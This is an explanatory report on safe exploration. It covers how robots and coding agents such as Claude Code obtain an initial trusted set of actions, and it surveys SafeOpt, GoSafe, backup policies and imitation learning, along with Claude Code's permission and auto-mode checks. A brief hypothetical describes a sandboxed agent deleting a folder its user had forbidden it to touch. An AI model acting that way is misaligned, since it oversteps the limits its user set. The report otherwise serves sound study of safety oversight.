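# Where an Autonomous AI System's Initial Trusted Region Comes From

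## Why must an autonomous system start with something already trusted?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out its own actions without a person confirming each one. Such systems often have to learn by trying things, and some trials do irreparable damage. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that improve from the results of their actions, call the problem of learning without such damage *safe exploration*. Builders of agents based on language models now face another form of this problem. In both fields, before the system first acts alone, someone has to decide what it may do.

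The rest of this report uses two examples. The first is a robot arm that tunes its own controller. The controller converts the gap between the arm's actual and intended positions into motor commands, and its *gains* are the numbers that set how strongly the motors respond to that gap. The arm tries different gains and keeps those that make it faster and more accurate, but some gains would make it shake or swing into whatever is nearby. The second example is a coding agent, which is a language model with access to a repository (a software project's files and their history) and a shell (the command line through which it can run programs, delete files and contact other machines). Claude Code, made by Anthropic, is one such agent.

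A *policy* is a rule that maps each situation to an action. The *trusted region* consists of the actions, states or policies that a system may currently use without a new check. The *starting set* is the trusted region when autonomous action begins, which papers on safe exploration call the safe seed or initial safe set. There are two kinds of error in setting its boundary. A *false-safe error* treats an unsafe action as safe, as when the arm tries a gain that flings its load across the room. These errors cause damage. A *false-unsafe error* treats a safe action as unsafe, as when the coding agent is not allowed to run the project's harmless tests and so cannot find out whether its repair worked. These errors make the system less useful, and enough of them can stop it from learning anything more.

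### Two environments that look the same

An autonomous system needs a trusted starting set because it cannot otherwise tell which first action is safe. Suppose a learner must choose between actions A and B in one of two environments. In the first, A does lasting harm and B does none; in the second, B does the harm and A does none. Both environments give the same readings until the learner acts, so it must make the same choice in both, or choose with the same odds if its procedure uses chance. If it picks A with probability p, the probability of harm is p in the first environment and 1 − p in the second. The larger of these is always at least one half. A coin toss achieves one half, and no procedure can do better.

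Having more actions to choose from does not by itself make the first move safer. If there are n actions and n possible environments, and a different action is the only harmless one in each environment, then the worst-case chance of harm on the first move is at least 1 − 1/n, which increases with n.

The robot arm can face this situation when its brakes are on and a sealed crate of unknown weight hangs from its gripper. If the crate is heavy, a low gain will let the arm sag into the table once the brakes release; if the crate is light, a high gain will make the arm oscillate. The sensors read the same in both cases until the arm moves. The coding agent can face it when a task calls for wiping a test database and the agent has two addresses with uninformative names, one for the test copy and the other for customers' live records. The agent could look inside before wiping anything, but looking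 would then be its first action, and someone has already judged that action harmless.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call a version of this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. The difficulty continues after the first step. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) pointed out earlier, in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, that any action an agent hasn't tried might lead to paradise or disaster, so ignoring it could mean missing paradise and trying it could be disastrous.

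This argument considers the worst case. In most real environments, a learner with sensible expectations would do far better than a coin flip. But those expectations are also outside knowledge, since they come from an engineer's model of the arm or the text on which a language model trained. If they are only probably correct, they make a harmless first move likely but don't guarantee it.

Assuming that similar choices have similar effects is not enough either. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) makes this assumption through a known Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a quantity can change as its input changes. But the method's margin of error is infinite wherever it has no nearby measurements, and it can certify a new state only by its closeness to one it has already certified. It therefore needs at least one certified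 state to start from.

### How the safe-exploration papers put it

Researchers mostly state the starting set as a numbered assumption and say little more about it. Murali and colleagues explain that without one, the agent cannot certify any state at time zero, so its first action would be unconstrained. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024) write in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* that without an assumption about the initial safe set, "we do not even know where to start the process". Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) write in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* that without some prior knowledge, no guarantee is possible for the first step or later steps. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, give the practical reason that random exploration has to visit a bad state before it can label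 that state as bad.

A trusted starting point can require more prior knowledge than it first appears. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that must keep its expected total cost in each episode of learning below a fixed limit. Which policies meet the limit depends on how the environment behaves, and the agent does not know that at the outset. Bura and colleagues therefore give it a *safe baseline policy*, a mediocre but acceptable way of acting, and call knowledge of a safe policy necessary for solving the problem. The agent must also know the baseline's expected cost, which must be strictly below the limit. The gap between that cost and the limit is in the denominator of their bound on the performance lost during learning, so a baseline that only just meets the limit makes the bound very weak. A policy counts as safe here if its expected cost is low enough,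 even if a single episode goes over the limit. Murali and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring every state the agent visits to be safe, with high probability over the whole run.

Plaut and colleagues group the known ways around Heaven or Hell into three kinds: assuming that the agent can recover from every error, giving it prior knowledge, or giving it outside help. Their own agent has no prior knowledge of its environment and asks a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations. It still starts with something trusted, because the method assumes that asking is harmless and that the mentor's answer is worth following.

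### What a starting set consists of

The simplest starting set is a list of permitted actions or parameters. For the arm, it might be a few gains that engineers have already tested, and for the coding agent, it might be the commands for reading and searching files. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026), the list is a finite library of flight controllers. Each one keeps the drone's tracking error inside a fixed region, so the learner can switch among them in any order without the error leaving that region.

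Being safe "in any order" is a strong property that most lists lack. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) constructed a small example in which a safe policy and an unsafe one pass through the same state and take the same action there. They concluded that safety is a property of policies and cannot be captured by labeling single states or actions. For example, the coding agent alters nothing by reading a file of passwords, and sending a request to an outside website is usually harmless, but if it does the first and then the second, it may have leaked the passwords. Roderick and colleagues therefore require the set to be *closed*, meaning that every state a permitted action can lead to must also have a permitted action. They compare the situation this rules out to that of a tightrope walker who has just lost balance and has not yet fallen, but for whom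 every remaining action ends in a fall.

A starting set can also be a region of states, which suits systems that have to travel. A robot arm that returns to rest after each trial can test the gains on its list in any order, but a rover on Mars can reach a safe patch of ground only by crossing other ground. Besides safety at each point, Prajapat and colleagues therefore require that a controller can keep the system inside the starting region indefinitely, and that the system can move between any two points in the region along a safe path. A single resting state meets both conditions.

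Or the designers may trust a *backup policy*, a cautious way of acting that takes over when the learning system might leave the trusted region. García and Fernández use a baseline controller for this. Their learner adds small random changes to familiar behaviour, and when it reaches a state unlike any in its memory, the baseline controller takes over and returns it to familiar states.

Finally, designers can trust a bounded environment and leave the system largely free to act inside it. The arm works in a cage with weak motors. The coding agent works in a container or virtual machine, which is an isolated software environment. Roderick and colleagues' tightrope walker practises on a rope a few feet off the ground, where a fall would do little harm.

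### Three meanings of "trusted"

Calling an action trusted can mean that someone has shown it to be safe, that it cannot do much harm, or that someone with the right to authorise it has done so. An action can have any one of these properties without the others, as the coding agent example shows.

The first example is authorisation in Claude Code's basic permission scheme. As Anthropic documents it, the agent can read and search files without approval, but needs a person's approval to run shell commands or edit files. If the person answers a shell request with "Yes, don't ask again", the permission becomes permanent for that command in that project. If the command runs the project's tests and a colleague later adds a test that empties a database, the agent can still run the command without approval, even though nobody has examined what it now does and nothing limits the damage.

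Limiting the harm an agent can do does not ensure that it takes only actions that are permitted and shown to be safe. Claude Code has a mode that skips permission prompts, and Anthropic tells users to run it only in isolated containers or virtual machines where the agent cannot cause damage. An agent in such a container might delete a folder that its user had told it to leave alone. If the folder is a disposable copy, the loss is trivial, but the agent has still done something that the user had forbidden and no one had shown to be safe.

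An agent may lack permission to take an action even when someone has shown that the action is safe. For example, a refactoring tool might prove that renaming a variable leaves a program's behaviour unchanged, but the agent is still not allowed to rename it if the organisation has barred the agent from editing the file that contains it.

These properties also depend on different mechanisms. The University of Vermont's guidance for Claude Code users explains that the program checks permission rules before a tool runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox whatever the command does. Nor does a person have to authorise each action when it happens. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the original default was to stop for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company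 made an automated check the default on several of its plans. A user who accepts that default authorises the check, which then allows actions it rates as safe and blocks those it rates as risky.

### Reversibility, and the trouble with doing nothing

If a system could easily undo every mistake, it could learn by trial and error and would hardly need a trusted starting set. Much of reinforcement learning assumes roughly this kind of world, called *ergodic*, in which the system can eventually reach any state from any other. Moldovan and Abbeel objected that most physical systems would break before they had explored much, and a crashed helicopter cannot return to flight on its own.

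In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that have no trusted starting point but are guaranteed to eventually act as well as possible from wherever they have ended up, in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent must keep trying everything forever. They proved that, unless the environment offers near-perfect reward forever, every event either happens or becomes permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. This includes the agent's own destruction, so the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself. The result concerns unlimited time and a very demanding guarantee, so it does not predict what a particular robot will do in a week, but it does weaken the hope that enough exploration can make up for lacking a safe place to start.

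Moldovan and Abbeel defined safety in terms of reversibility. In their definition, a system explores from a fixed home state and is recalled at a random moment. The exploration is safe at a chosen level, say 95 percent, if some single return policy, fixed in advance, brings the system home with at least that probability. They showed why it must be a single policy with a version of the two-environment argument that concerns the last step instead of the first. Two maps are equally likely, and from a certain point the way home runs through one place on the first map and another place on the second. A way back exists on either map, but a system that does not know which map is right cannot rely on finding it.

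Whether a coding agent's actions can be reversed depends on saved history, backups, and other people's copies, all of which lie outside the agent. When Anthropic released its automated check as a research preview, The Decoder reported that it blocked production deployments, mass deletions in cloud storage, and force pushes, which overwrite a project's shared history, by default. It allowed file operations in the agent's working directory and web requests that only read. These defaults roughly separate actions a developer can undo alone from those they can't, but there are exceptions in both directions. The check allows the agent to delete a local file that was never saved to the project's history, which can't be recovered, and it blocks deployments, which engineers can often roll back, although this doesn't undo the effects on customers who used them in the meantime.

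Doing nothing is a good first member of the starting set for a parked robot, but it can be dangerous for other systems. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) examined methods that penalise an agent for changing the world compared with a default such as inaction. They observed that inaction suits a cleaning robot, but a car on a highway will probably crash if its driver does nothing. Starting the comparison from the moment the agent takes control does not help if the car is already moving. Similarly, if a coding agent is halfway through converting a database from one format to another, stopping may be the most damaging choice available.

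In flight, then, the safe default has to be an action that somebody designed. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so the backup controller in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) flies a steady circle that stays within the permitted airspace. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) sets out a series of defaults for a drone over a city. The drone hovers if it loses an outside service temporarily, returns to base if it loses communication permanently, and makes an emergency landing if it can no longer navigate but can still steer. If it can do none of these, it stops its engines and opens a parachute. Each default depends on some equipment still working, and someone must have established beforehand that it will. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a simpler solution, in which a novice pilot of a model helicopter starts in a region where doing nothing is still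 an option, flying so low that the helicopter would come down safely if switched off.

Prajapat and colleagues note that a robot can often stay safe by standing still but then fail at its task, because standing still does not reveal which other places are safe. A useful starting set therefore has to contain at least one action that does some work or yields some information. The knowledge that this action is acceptable can come from demonstrations and existing controllers, from a sandbox that limits what any action can touch, from a person who approves it, or from rules that someone writes in advance or a reviewing model applies.

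## How can a small safe set grow without an unsafe step?

Suppose engineers have tested one gain on the robot arm and found it acceptable but slow. Better gains probably exist, but so do gains that would shake the arm apart. The arm can search for a better gain without trying a destructive one if each safe test also gives information about nearby untested gains.

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presented SafeOpt, an algorithm that much of the later work on this idea builds on. One application was electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after an injury, where the right electrodes make the leg muscles respond but a bad choice is often painful. Doctors can start from a tolerable setting and move to similar ones, but they can't try settings at random.

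### How SafeOpt chooses each test

SafeOpt works with a finite list of candidate settings. Each setting x has a score f(x), which is unknown in advance and can only be measured with noise. A setting is safe if its score is at least a threshold h. The user supplies a starting set of one or more safe settings and a Lipschitz constant L, such that the scores of two settings a distance d apart differ by at most L × d.

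The algorithm estimates f with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. The user also chooses a formula called the *kernel*, which sets how closely the scores of two settings tend to agree, usually according to how far apart they are. Each measurement makes the functions that pass near it more probable and the others less so. At every setting the distribution then has a mean μ(x), which is the best estimate of the score, and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near tested settings and large far away from them. SafeOpt turns these into a lower bound ℓ(x) and an upper bound u(x):

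ℓ(x) = μ(x) − √β · σ(x)

u(x) = μ(x) + √β · σ(x)

The number β controls how wide the bounds are. Sui and colleagues give a formula for β that, with probability at least 1 − δ, keeps the true score between the bounds at every setting in every round. If δ is 0.05, the chance that any bound fails during the run is at most 5 percent. The formula requires a limit, set beforehand, on how irregular f can be. SafeOpt also keeps the tightest bounds found so far, so a later measurement can narrow the interval at a setting but never widen it.

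The lower bound determines what the system may try. A new setting x′ joins the trusted region if, for some setting x already in the region,

ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

Here d(x, x′) is the distance between the two settings. The left-hand side is the lowest score x′ could have, because the score at x is at least ℓ(x) and can fall by at most L · d(x, x′) between x and x′. If L is too small or the bounds are too narrow, an unsafe setting can satisfy the rule.

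SafeOpt then chooses its next test from two groups of trusted settings. A *potential expander* is a trusted setting whose test might enlarge the region. Suppose h = 0 and L = 2, and the bounds at some trusted setting are 0.4 and 0.8. The lower bound admits every candidate within 0.2 of that setting. If the true score were 0.8, candidates up to 0.4 away could join, so the setting is a potential expander if any candidate within 0.4 is still uncertified. A *potential maximiser* is a trusted setting that could still be the best one, because its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the region.

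SafeOpt tests whichever setting across these two groups has the widest gap between its bounds. It then adds the measurement to the Gaussian process, recomputes the bounds and the trusted region, and repeats. The region may take several tests to grow, because one noisy measurement may not raise a lower bound far enough to add a new setting.

The expanders matter because testing a mediocre setting at the edge of the region is often the best way to enlarge it. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tests the trusted setting with the highest upper bound. In simulations of 100 random functions, each from 100 starting points, the simpler rule found worse settings on average. It sometimes got stuck because it didn't test low-scoring settings near the boundary, which would have expanded the region to include better ones.

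They also ran the algorithms on recorded data, including 351 spinal stimulations of injured rats and a public collection of film ratings. A standard algorithm with no safety rule soon chose settings below the threshold. In one film example, it started from a user's love of *Return of the Jedi*, and its fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below that user's threshold. SafeOpt also made some unsafe choices on the film data, though very rarely. One might expect some, because real ratings need not obey the mathematical assumptions.

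### A worked example on a line

The expansion rule is easiest to follow without noise, when one test reveals the score exactly and ℓ(x) = f(x). Let x be how far the arm's gain is above the tested gain. Let f(x) be the permitted amount of shaking minus the actual amount, scaled so that the tested gain scores 1. A gain is safe if f(x) ≥ 0, so h = 0. Near the start, the true curve is f(x) = 1 − 0.8x, but the arm doesn't have this formula. The engineers have given it only L = 2, which is cautious because the true curve has a steepness of 0.8.

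At x = 0 the score is 1. A gain at distance d could score as little as 1 − 2d, which is still at least zero if d is no more than 0.5. The arm can therefore move to x = 0.5, where it measures 0.6 and gains the right to go another 0.3. Each test at the edge of the trusted region extends it by half the measured score:

| Gain tested (x) | Score f(x) | Distance added, f(x) ÷ 2 | New certified limit |
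|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 0.98 | 0.216 | 0.108 | 1.088 |

The steps shrink because the safety margin shrinks. Each step covers 40 percent of the distance left to x = 1.25, where the true score reaches zero, so the certified limit approaches 1.25 without passing it. If the engineers had known that the slope was exactly 0.8, the first test alone would have certified everything up to 1.25, but their caution means the arm needs extra tests.

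SafeOpt can also stop expanding before it reaches every safe candidate. It chooses from a finite list, and if the candidates on the line are 0.1 apart, expansion stops as soon as the permitted step is too short to reach the next one. With L = 2 that happens at x = 1.1, although 1.2 is also safe, and with L = 4 it happens at x = 0.8. Excluding these safe candidates is a false-unsafe error.

Measurement noise has a similar effect. Repeated tests can measure a score only to within some error ε, so a cautious rule must subtract ε as well. If ε = 0.1, the limit in the example approaches 1.125 instead of 1.25.

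### What the starting set puts out of reach

Now suppose the arm shakes too much only over a middle range of gains. The score keeps falling to −0.2 at x = 1.5, climbs back to zero at x = 2 and reaches 1.5 at x = 3. Gains above 2 are safe, and x = 3 has a larger margin than the gain the engineers started with, but SafeOpt will never try it.

More tests would not let the rule certify a gain of 3 from the left side. If the rule certifies a setting at some distance from x, it also certifies every setting closer to x in the same direction, because the possible fall in the score is smaller. To reach 3, it would therefore have to certify the gains between 1.25 and 2, which are unsafe. With a correct L, the rule never certifies an unsafe gain.

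Sui and colleagues define this limit precisely. They start from a set S and add every setting x′ for which some x in S satisfies f(x) − ε − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h. They repeat this with the enlarged set until no more settings can be added, and call the result the *reachable safe set*. They observe that an algorithm that can learn f only to within ε could never establish that a setting outside this set is safe. They therefore require SafeOpt to find the best setting in the reachable safe set, rather than the best safe setting overall.

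Their main theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every test is safe and SafeOpt eventually finds a setting whose score is within ε of that reachable best. The bound on the number of tests grows with the size of the reachable set and with 1/ε², so halving the permitted error at least quadruples the bound.

The starting set therefore determines which solutions the system can ever find, as well as making the first test safe. If the engineers had started the arm at x = 3, it would have explored the region on that side of the gap and missed the one around zero. Even with unlimited time, two teams using the same arm and algorithm could settle on different controllers because they happened to trust different first settings.

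### Testing the method on a flying robot

The original SafeOpt uses one score to measure both performance and safety. This suits the film recommender, where a bad film is the only harm, but a robot can do its task well while behaving dangerously. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extends the method to model performance and each safety limit separately. A setting joins the trusted region only if it satisfies every limit.

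They tested the extended method on a small four-rotor drone that had to move one metre sideways and hold its new position. In the first experiment they tuned two gains, starting from a pair that flew poorly but stably, over a search range that deliberately included values certain to cause a crash. The only safety requirement was that a controller should not perform much worse than the initial one. Over 30 test flights the algorithm never chose gains that performed below the safety threshold, and it found a controller that moved the drone faster and more smoothly. The algorithm first tested settings very close to the starting pair, then spread out across the safe region, and finally concentrated on the most promising area.

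A second experiment, with a more complex controller, showed why the separate limits matter. When Berkenkamp and colleagues defined safety by tracking error alone, the algorithm moved towards very aggressive settings because they bring the drone to its target quickly. These settings also amplify noise in the sensor readings, and the researchers had to stop after a serious crash. They then limited the drone's rotation to 0.5 radians per second, and the algorithm stopped expanding the safe set before it broke this limit. The crash was a false-safe error in the definition of safety, because the settings were acceptable by the measure that the algorithm had.

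The team also used one trusted region to start another. After tuning the drone to fly a circle at 1 metre per second, they gave the Gaussian process the flying speed as an extra input, so that results at one speed counted as evidence about similar speeds. They could then raise the speed in steps to 1.8 metres per second. At every step, they chose a speed for which the model already certified at least one setting, as their theory requires. If the system has no certified setting for a new situation, it has to stop and ask an expert.

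In these flights the researchers didn't use L, because it is hard to choose a suitable value. They added a setting to the safe set whenever the Gaussian process's lower bound for it was above the threshold. The safety proof still holds under this rule, but it is difficult to prove that the algorithm will explore the whole reachable set. The researchers also fixed the width of the bounds at two standard deviations, which roughly limits the chance of failure in each test instead of over the whole run.

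Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, made the same choice and also changed how the algorithm picks its tests. SafeOpt tests the setting it is most uncertain about, which may help certify others. Their method directly calculates which trusted setting would reveal most about whether some uncertified setting is safe. They report that it needs fewer tests, but it still starts from a single setting that someone has declared safe and aims only for the best setting reachable from there.

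### Asking for a larger starting set

More knowledge at the start can remove this limit. Suppose the engineers know that the arm's safety score is a parabola, though not which one. Three exact measurements determine a parabola. If the scores are 2 at x = 0, 1.44 at x = 0.2 and 0.75 at x = 0.5, the curve must be x² − 3x + 2, which is negative between 1 and 2 and positive again above 2. The arm can then go directly to x = 2.5 without testing any gain in the unsafe range.

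*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) develops a general version of this idea. Its algorithm first tests randomly chosen actions from the starting set for a fixed number of rounds. It then always chooses the most promising action among those whose lower bound is above the threshold. With a stronger assumption about the starting set, the paper can compare the algorithm with the best of all actions that are safe by a margin of ε, even if a gap separates that action from the starting set. The algorithm doesn't need a Lipschitz constant.

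The stronger assumption is that the starting set contains enough *independent* actions, meaning actions whose results together determine the whole safety function. If the safety score is a linear function of d parameters, d suitable actions are enough. For the smooth functions that researchers usually assume, the number needed is on the order of (d + log(T/ε))^d, where T is the number of rounds. With 500 rounds and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constant factors, that is about 160 safe actions for two parameters and more than 20 million for six. Nobody can confirm by hand that millions of actions are safe, so the approach is practical mainly when the safety limit has a simple form.

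The starting actions must also differ enough from one another. In the parabola example, three measurements taken very close together would determine the curve if they were exact, but even slight noise would make the prediction at x = 2.5 useless. In Amani and colleagues' analysis, the first phase gets longer as the starting actions become more alike.

Their simulations, with 100 possible actions, show what happens when the assumption fails. They compared algorithms by *regret*, the performance lost by not choosing the best action from the beginning. With a large enough starting set, their algorithm beat two SafeOpt-style methods, whose reachable sets didn't contain the best action. With a small starting set it performed poorly, and with a medium-sized set one of the SafeOpt-style methods did better on average.

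### Crossing a gap with a backup policy

In SafeOpt, a trial runs to its end once it has begun, but with a robot, a person or a program can often watch the trial and step in. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) use such interventions in *GoSafe* to find safe regions that SafeOpt cannot reach. They note that separate safe regions occur even in simple linear control systems.

GoSafe has three stages. It first runs ordinary SafeOpt, which tests controller settings from one fixed initial state. When this yields nothing more, it also starts trials from other states to learn the states from which a certified controller can keep the robot safe. These controllers become backup policies. In the last stage, GoSafe tries settings from anywhere in the range, including ones that might be unsafe, and monitors the robot's state. If the state reaches the border of the region from which a backup will work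 with high probability, the backup takes over and the algorithm marks the setting as interrupted. If the trial ends without an interruption, the setting joins the trusted region, and SafeOpt can start again from there.

The arm could cross the gap in its gains this way, by trying a gain of x = 3 while a program monitored its movement, ready to restore the original gain. GoSafe crosses a gap between settings, while the robot's physical state stays inside the trusted region throughout. The method works only because the earlier stages have mapped that region.

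Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to keep a pole balanced upright at its end. After 20 trials of ordinary SafeOpt and 100 trials to map the states, GoSafe tested settings across the whole range. The backup policy had to interrupt most of these trials, but one eventually succeeded in a separate safe region, where the algorithm found a slightly better controller. The pole never fell. A competing method that merely avoids settings likely to fail found a similar controller in 28 trials in one run and 18 in another, but the pole fell 10 times in the first and 7 in the second.

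GoSafe can still miss the best controller. It is guaranteed to find it only if that controller, starting from the usual state, never takes the robot to the border of the largest region the algorithm can map safely. A controller that swings widely before settling would trigger the backup every time, even if letting it continue would have been safe.

The method also needs harm to develop slowly enough for the backup to prevent it. The researchers could measure the pendulum only 50 times per second, so they switched to the backup well before the estimated margin reached zero. Many of a coding agent's actions give no such warning. For example, a command that deletes a live database may finish before the backup can stop it.

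### Expanding by analogy

A more basic difficulty in applying SafeOpt to the coding agent is that the method needs a useful measure of distance. Gains that are close in value usually have similar effects, but commands that look alike may not. On a Unix system, "rm -r build/*" empties one folder. With a space before the slash, the command tries to delete everything on the machine, so no useful Lipschitz constant exists when distance is measured in keystrokes.

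Roderick and colleagues replace closeness with *analogies* that the designer supplies. In their tightrope example, each position on the low practice rope corresponds to the same position on the high rope, and a step has the same effect on both. The walker can therefore learn about the dangerous rope without touching it. Similarly, a coding agent might test a database change on a copy, provided someone has established that the copy behaves like the original.

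The designer specifies which outcomes of two actions correspond and sets a limit, Δ, on how much the actions' outcome probabilities can differ. Δ is 0 if the probabilities match exactly and 2 if the actions have no corresponding outcomes. The system can then apply what it learns about a trusted action to the analogous untrusted one, allowing for a difference of up to Δ.

The system must also know every result an action could have, since a single overlooked one might be fatal. Roderick and colleagues therefore assume that every possible outcome has at least a known minimum probability τ. If τ is 0.1, then 44 trials of an action reduce the chance of missing a particular outcome to below 1 percent. For the region to expand fully, their proof requires analogies with Δ no greater than τ/4, or 0.025 in this example, so the designer has to know in advance that the practice rope is that good a match.

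### Why a moving robot must be able to return

SafeOpt assumes that one test doesn't affect what the system can do next. That holds for a robot arm that returns to rest between trials, but not for a rover. Moldovan and Abbeel had earlier addressed a more general problem, in which the system must be able to return safely from any state it visits. Sui and colleagues acknowledge this, but chose the simpler problem because it allows simpler algorithms and stronger guarantees.

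Consider a rover on a low ledge above flat, firm ground. It can drop down safely, but it can't climb back up. If the ground below leads nowhere else, the rover will be stuck there, unharmed, for the rest of its mission. Roderick and colleagues call such places "safe islands". A rule that checked only whether each new position was safe would lead the rover onto one.

They therefore add a return condition. An action belongs to the safe region only if some policy leads from it back to the starting set with probability one, without taking a dangerous action on the way. The system must establish this before it first steps outside its trusted region, so it needs evidence about both the action it is about to take and every action on the way back. The tightrope walker practises crossing, turning around and coming back on the low rope before stepping onto the high one. The starting set also becomes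 the reference point for all later exploration, because the system must always be able to return to it.

Roderick and colleagues' algorithm entered no dangerous states in tests in two simulated worlds, a grid of islands surrounded by dangerous cells and a platform game in which a bad jump could doom the player several moves later. Three standard learning algorithms without safety rules, given the same analogies, entered dangerous states between 85 and 5,016 times on average in the grid world and between 83 and 768 times in the game. To save effort, the safe algorithm expanded its region only in directions that might lead to the goal.

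### What recent methods still assume

Work from 2025 and 2026 has made these methods easier to use, but they still need something trusted to start from, such as the circling backup controller of 2025 or the certified state that Murali and colleagues require.

SafeOpt's bounds require limits on the true function's irregularity and slope, which engineers rarely know. Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*. Their method generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far and uses the highest and lowest values at each setting as its bounds. The designer has to describe how to generate functions of the same kind as the true one, instead of giving a limit on slope. The team tuned a real Furuta pendulum in 20 trials without breaking a safety limit, starting from a setting they already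 knew to be safe.

In *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), at the telecommunications company Ericsson, applied a SafeOpt-style method to simulated mobile phone antennas. Their safety limit requires a minimum number of users to have an acceptable signal. One test on a real network can take up to a day, and they warn that a small or badly placed starting set can slow the search or trap it at a poor setting. To address this, their algorithm finds the antenna whose past results most resemble those of the new one and adds ten of that antenna's data points to the new antenna's model before the first test.

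In one simulated run, the borrowed data gave the new antenna three separate safe regions at once, which expansion from a single point with a Lipschitz constant could not have done. But the algorithm had not tested those regions on the new antenna. Their safety depended on how similar the two antennas were, which the algorithm judged from a different parameter, for example using results for beam width to choose a partner for tuning tilt. The method still needs an initial safe setting for the new antenna, which Castell Blasco and Bouton expect experts to take from how operators already run their networks.

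## Can demonstrations or an existing controller supply the starting set?

Industries other than mobile telephony also have working systems that can supply a starting set. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, observe that many industries already use controllers that engineers have verified as safe, even if the controllers perform modestly. A designer without such a controller can train a policy to imitate an expert. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) suggests obtaining the first safe policy from a simulator or recorded demonstrations.

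A learning system has to do things that an existing controller's record doesn't cover. The methods below differ in how they move from recorded behavior to new behavior.

### Experimenting around a controller that works

Running an existing controller unchanged is safe, but the system learns little from it. Huang and colleagues let the agent deviate from it by a measured amount. They scale costs so that the total for one run can't exceed 1. Like Bura and colleagues, they give the agent a baseline controller whose expected cost is below the limit by a known margin. The agent follows the baseline except at a few steps, where it acts at random with a small probability. If it does this at 2 steps with probability 0.02, the expected cost rises by at most 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. With a limit of 0.5, the expected cost stays within the limit if the baseline's is 0.4, but could exceed it if the baseline's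 is 0.48.

At first the baseline is the only policy in the trusted region. The agent builds a model of the environment from its runs and calculates how far off the model's cost predictions could be. When the baseline's predicted cost plus this possible error falls far enough below the limit, the agent adds every other policy that passes a similar test to the trusted region.

García and Fernández rely on similarity to past behaviour instead of a cost margin. Their program first records the baseline controller's behaviour as a set of cases, each containing a state, the action the controller took there, and an estimate of the reward that followed. For the robot arm, a state might be a list of joint angles and speeds. In a new state, the program finds the nearest stored one. If the distance is at most a threshold θ, the state counts as known and the program may experiment around the stored action.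 Otherwise the baseline controller takes over. With θ = 0.1, a state 0.07 away from the nearest case is known and a state 0.13 away is not.

This test measures unfamiliarity, so García and Fernández have to assume that every dangerous state is unfamiliar. If θ is large, the program may treat a dangerous state as known because it lies near a harmless one, which is a false-safe error. If θ is small, the baseline takes over so often that the program learns little. García and Fernández use straight-line distance between lists of numbers, which they acknowledge does not suit many problems. They keep to tasks where it had already worked, such as parking a car and hovering a helicopter. If the arm's sensors record only its joints, a state with a technician's hand beside the gripper is at distance zero from the same state without the hand.

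The baseline controller must also work in the states where it takes over. By definition, these are unlike any state in which the program has observed it working.

### Why copying errors can compound

The baseline controller remains available in both of these methods. When the demonstrator is a person, engineers often train a program to copy the demonstrations, called *imitation learning*, and then let the copy act alone. The copy may be unsafe even if the demonstrator is safe. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the copy's errors can compound, because each action affects which states it reaches next.

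Suppose a task takes T steps, and a mistake costs at most 1 per step. In the states that the expert visits, the copy chooses a different action from the expert with average probability ε. The chance that it departs from the expert at some point in the run is then at most T × ε. After that, it may be in a state that no demonstration covers, and it could make a mistake at every remaining step, at a cost of up to T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

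T × ε × T = T²ε

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the chance of departing from the expert is at most 0.1 and the resulting penalty is at most 100, so the expected extra penalty is at most 10. If each mistake added one unit and the copy then carried on as before, the expected extra penalty would be only Tε = 0.1. Doubling the length of the task would raise the bound from 10 to 40, and the 0.1 to 0.2.

The larger figure is a worst case, but some tasks reach it. The robot arm could come close if its demonstrator always kept the gripper centred over a conveyor belt. Once the copy had drifted a few centimetres to one side, its training would contain no examples of how to return, and each new error could move it further away.

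Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The expert first performs the task, and the program trains a copy. The copy then performs the task while the expert gives the correct action for every state it reaches. The program adds these answers to the earlier data, trains a new copy on all of it, and repeats. This way, the copy learns what to do in the states that its own mistakes lead to.
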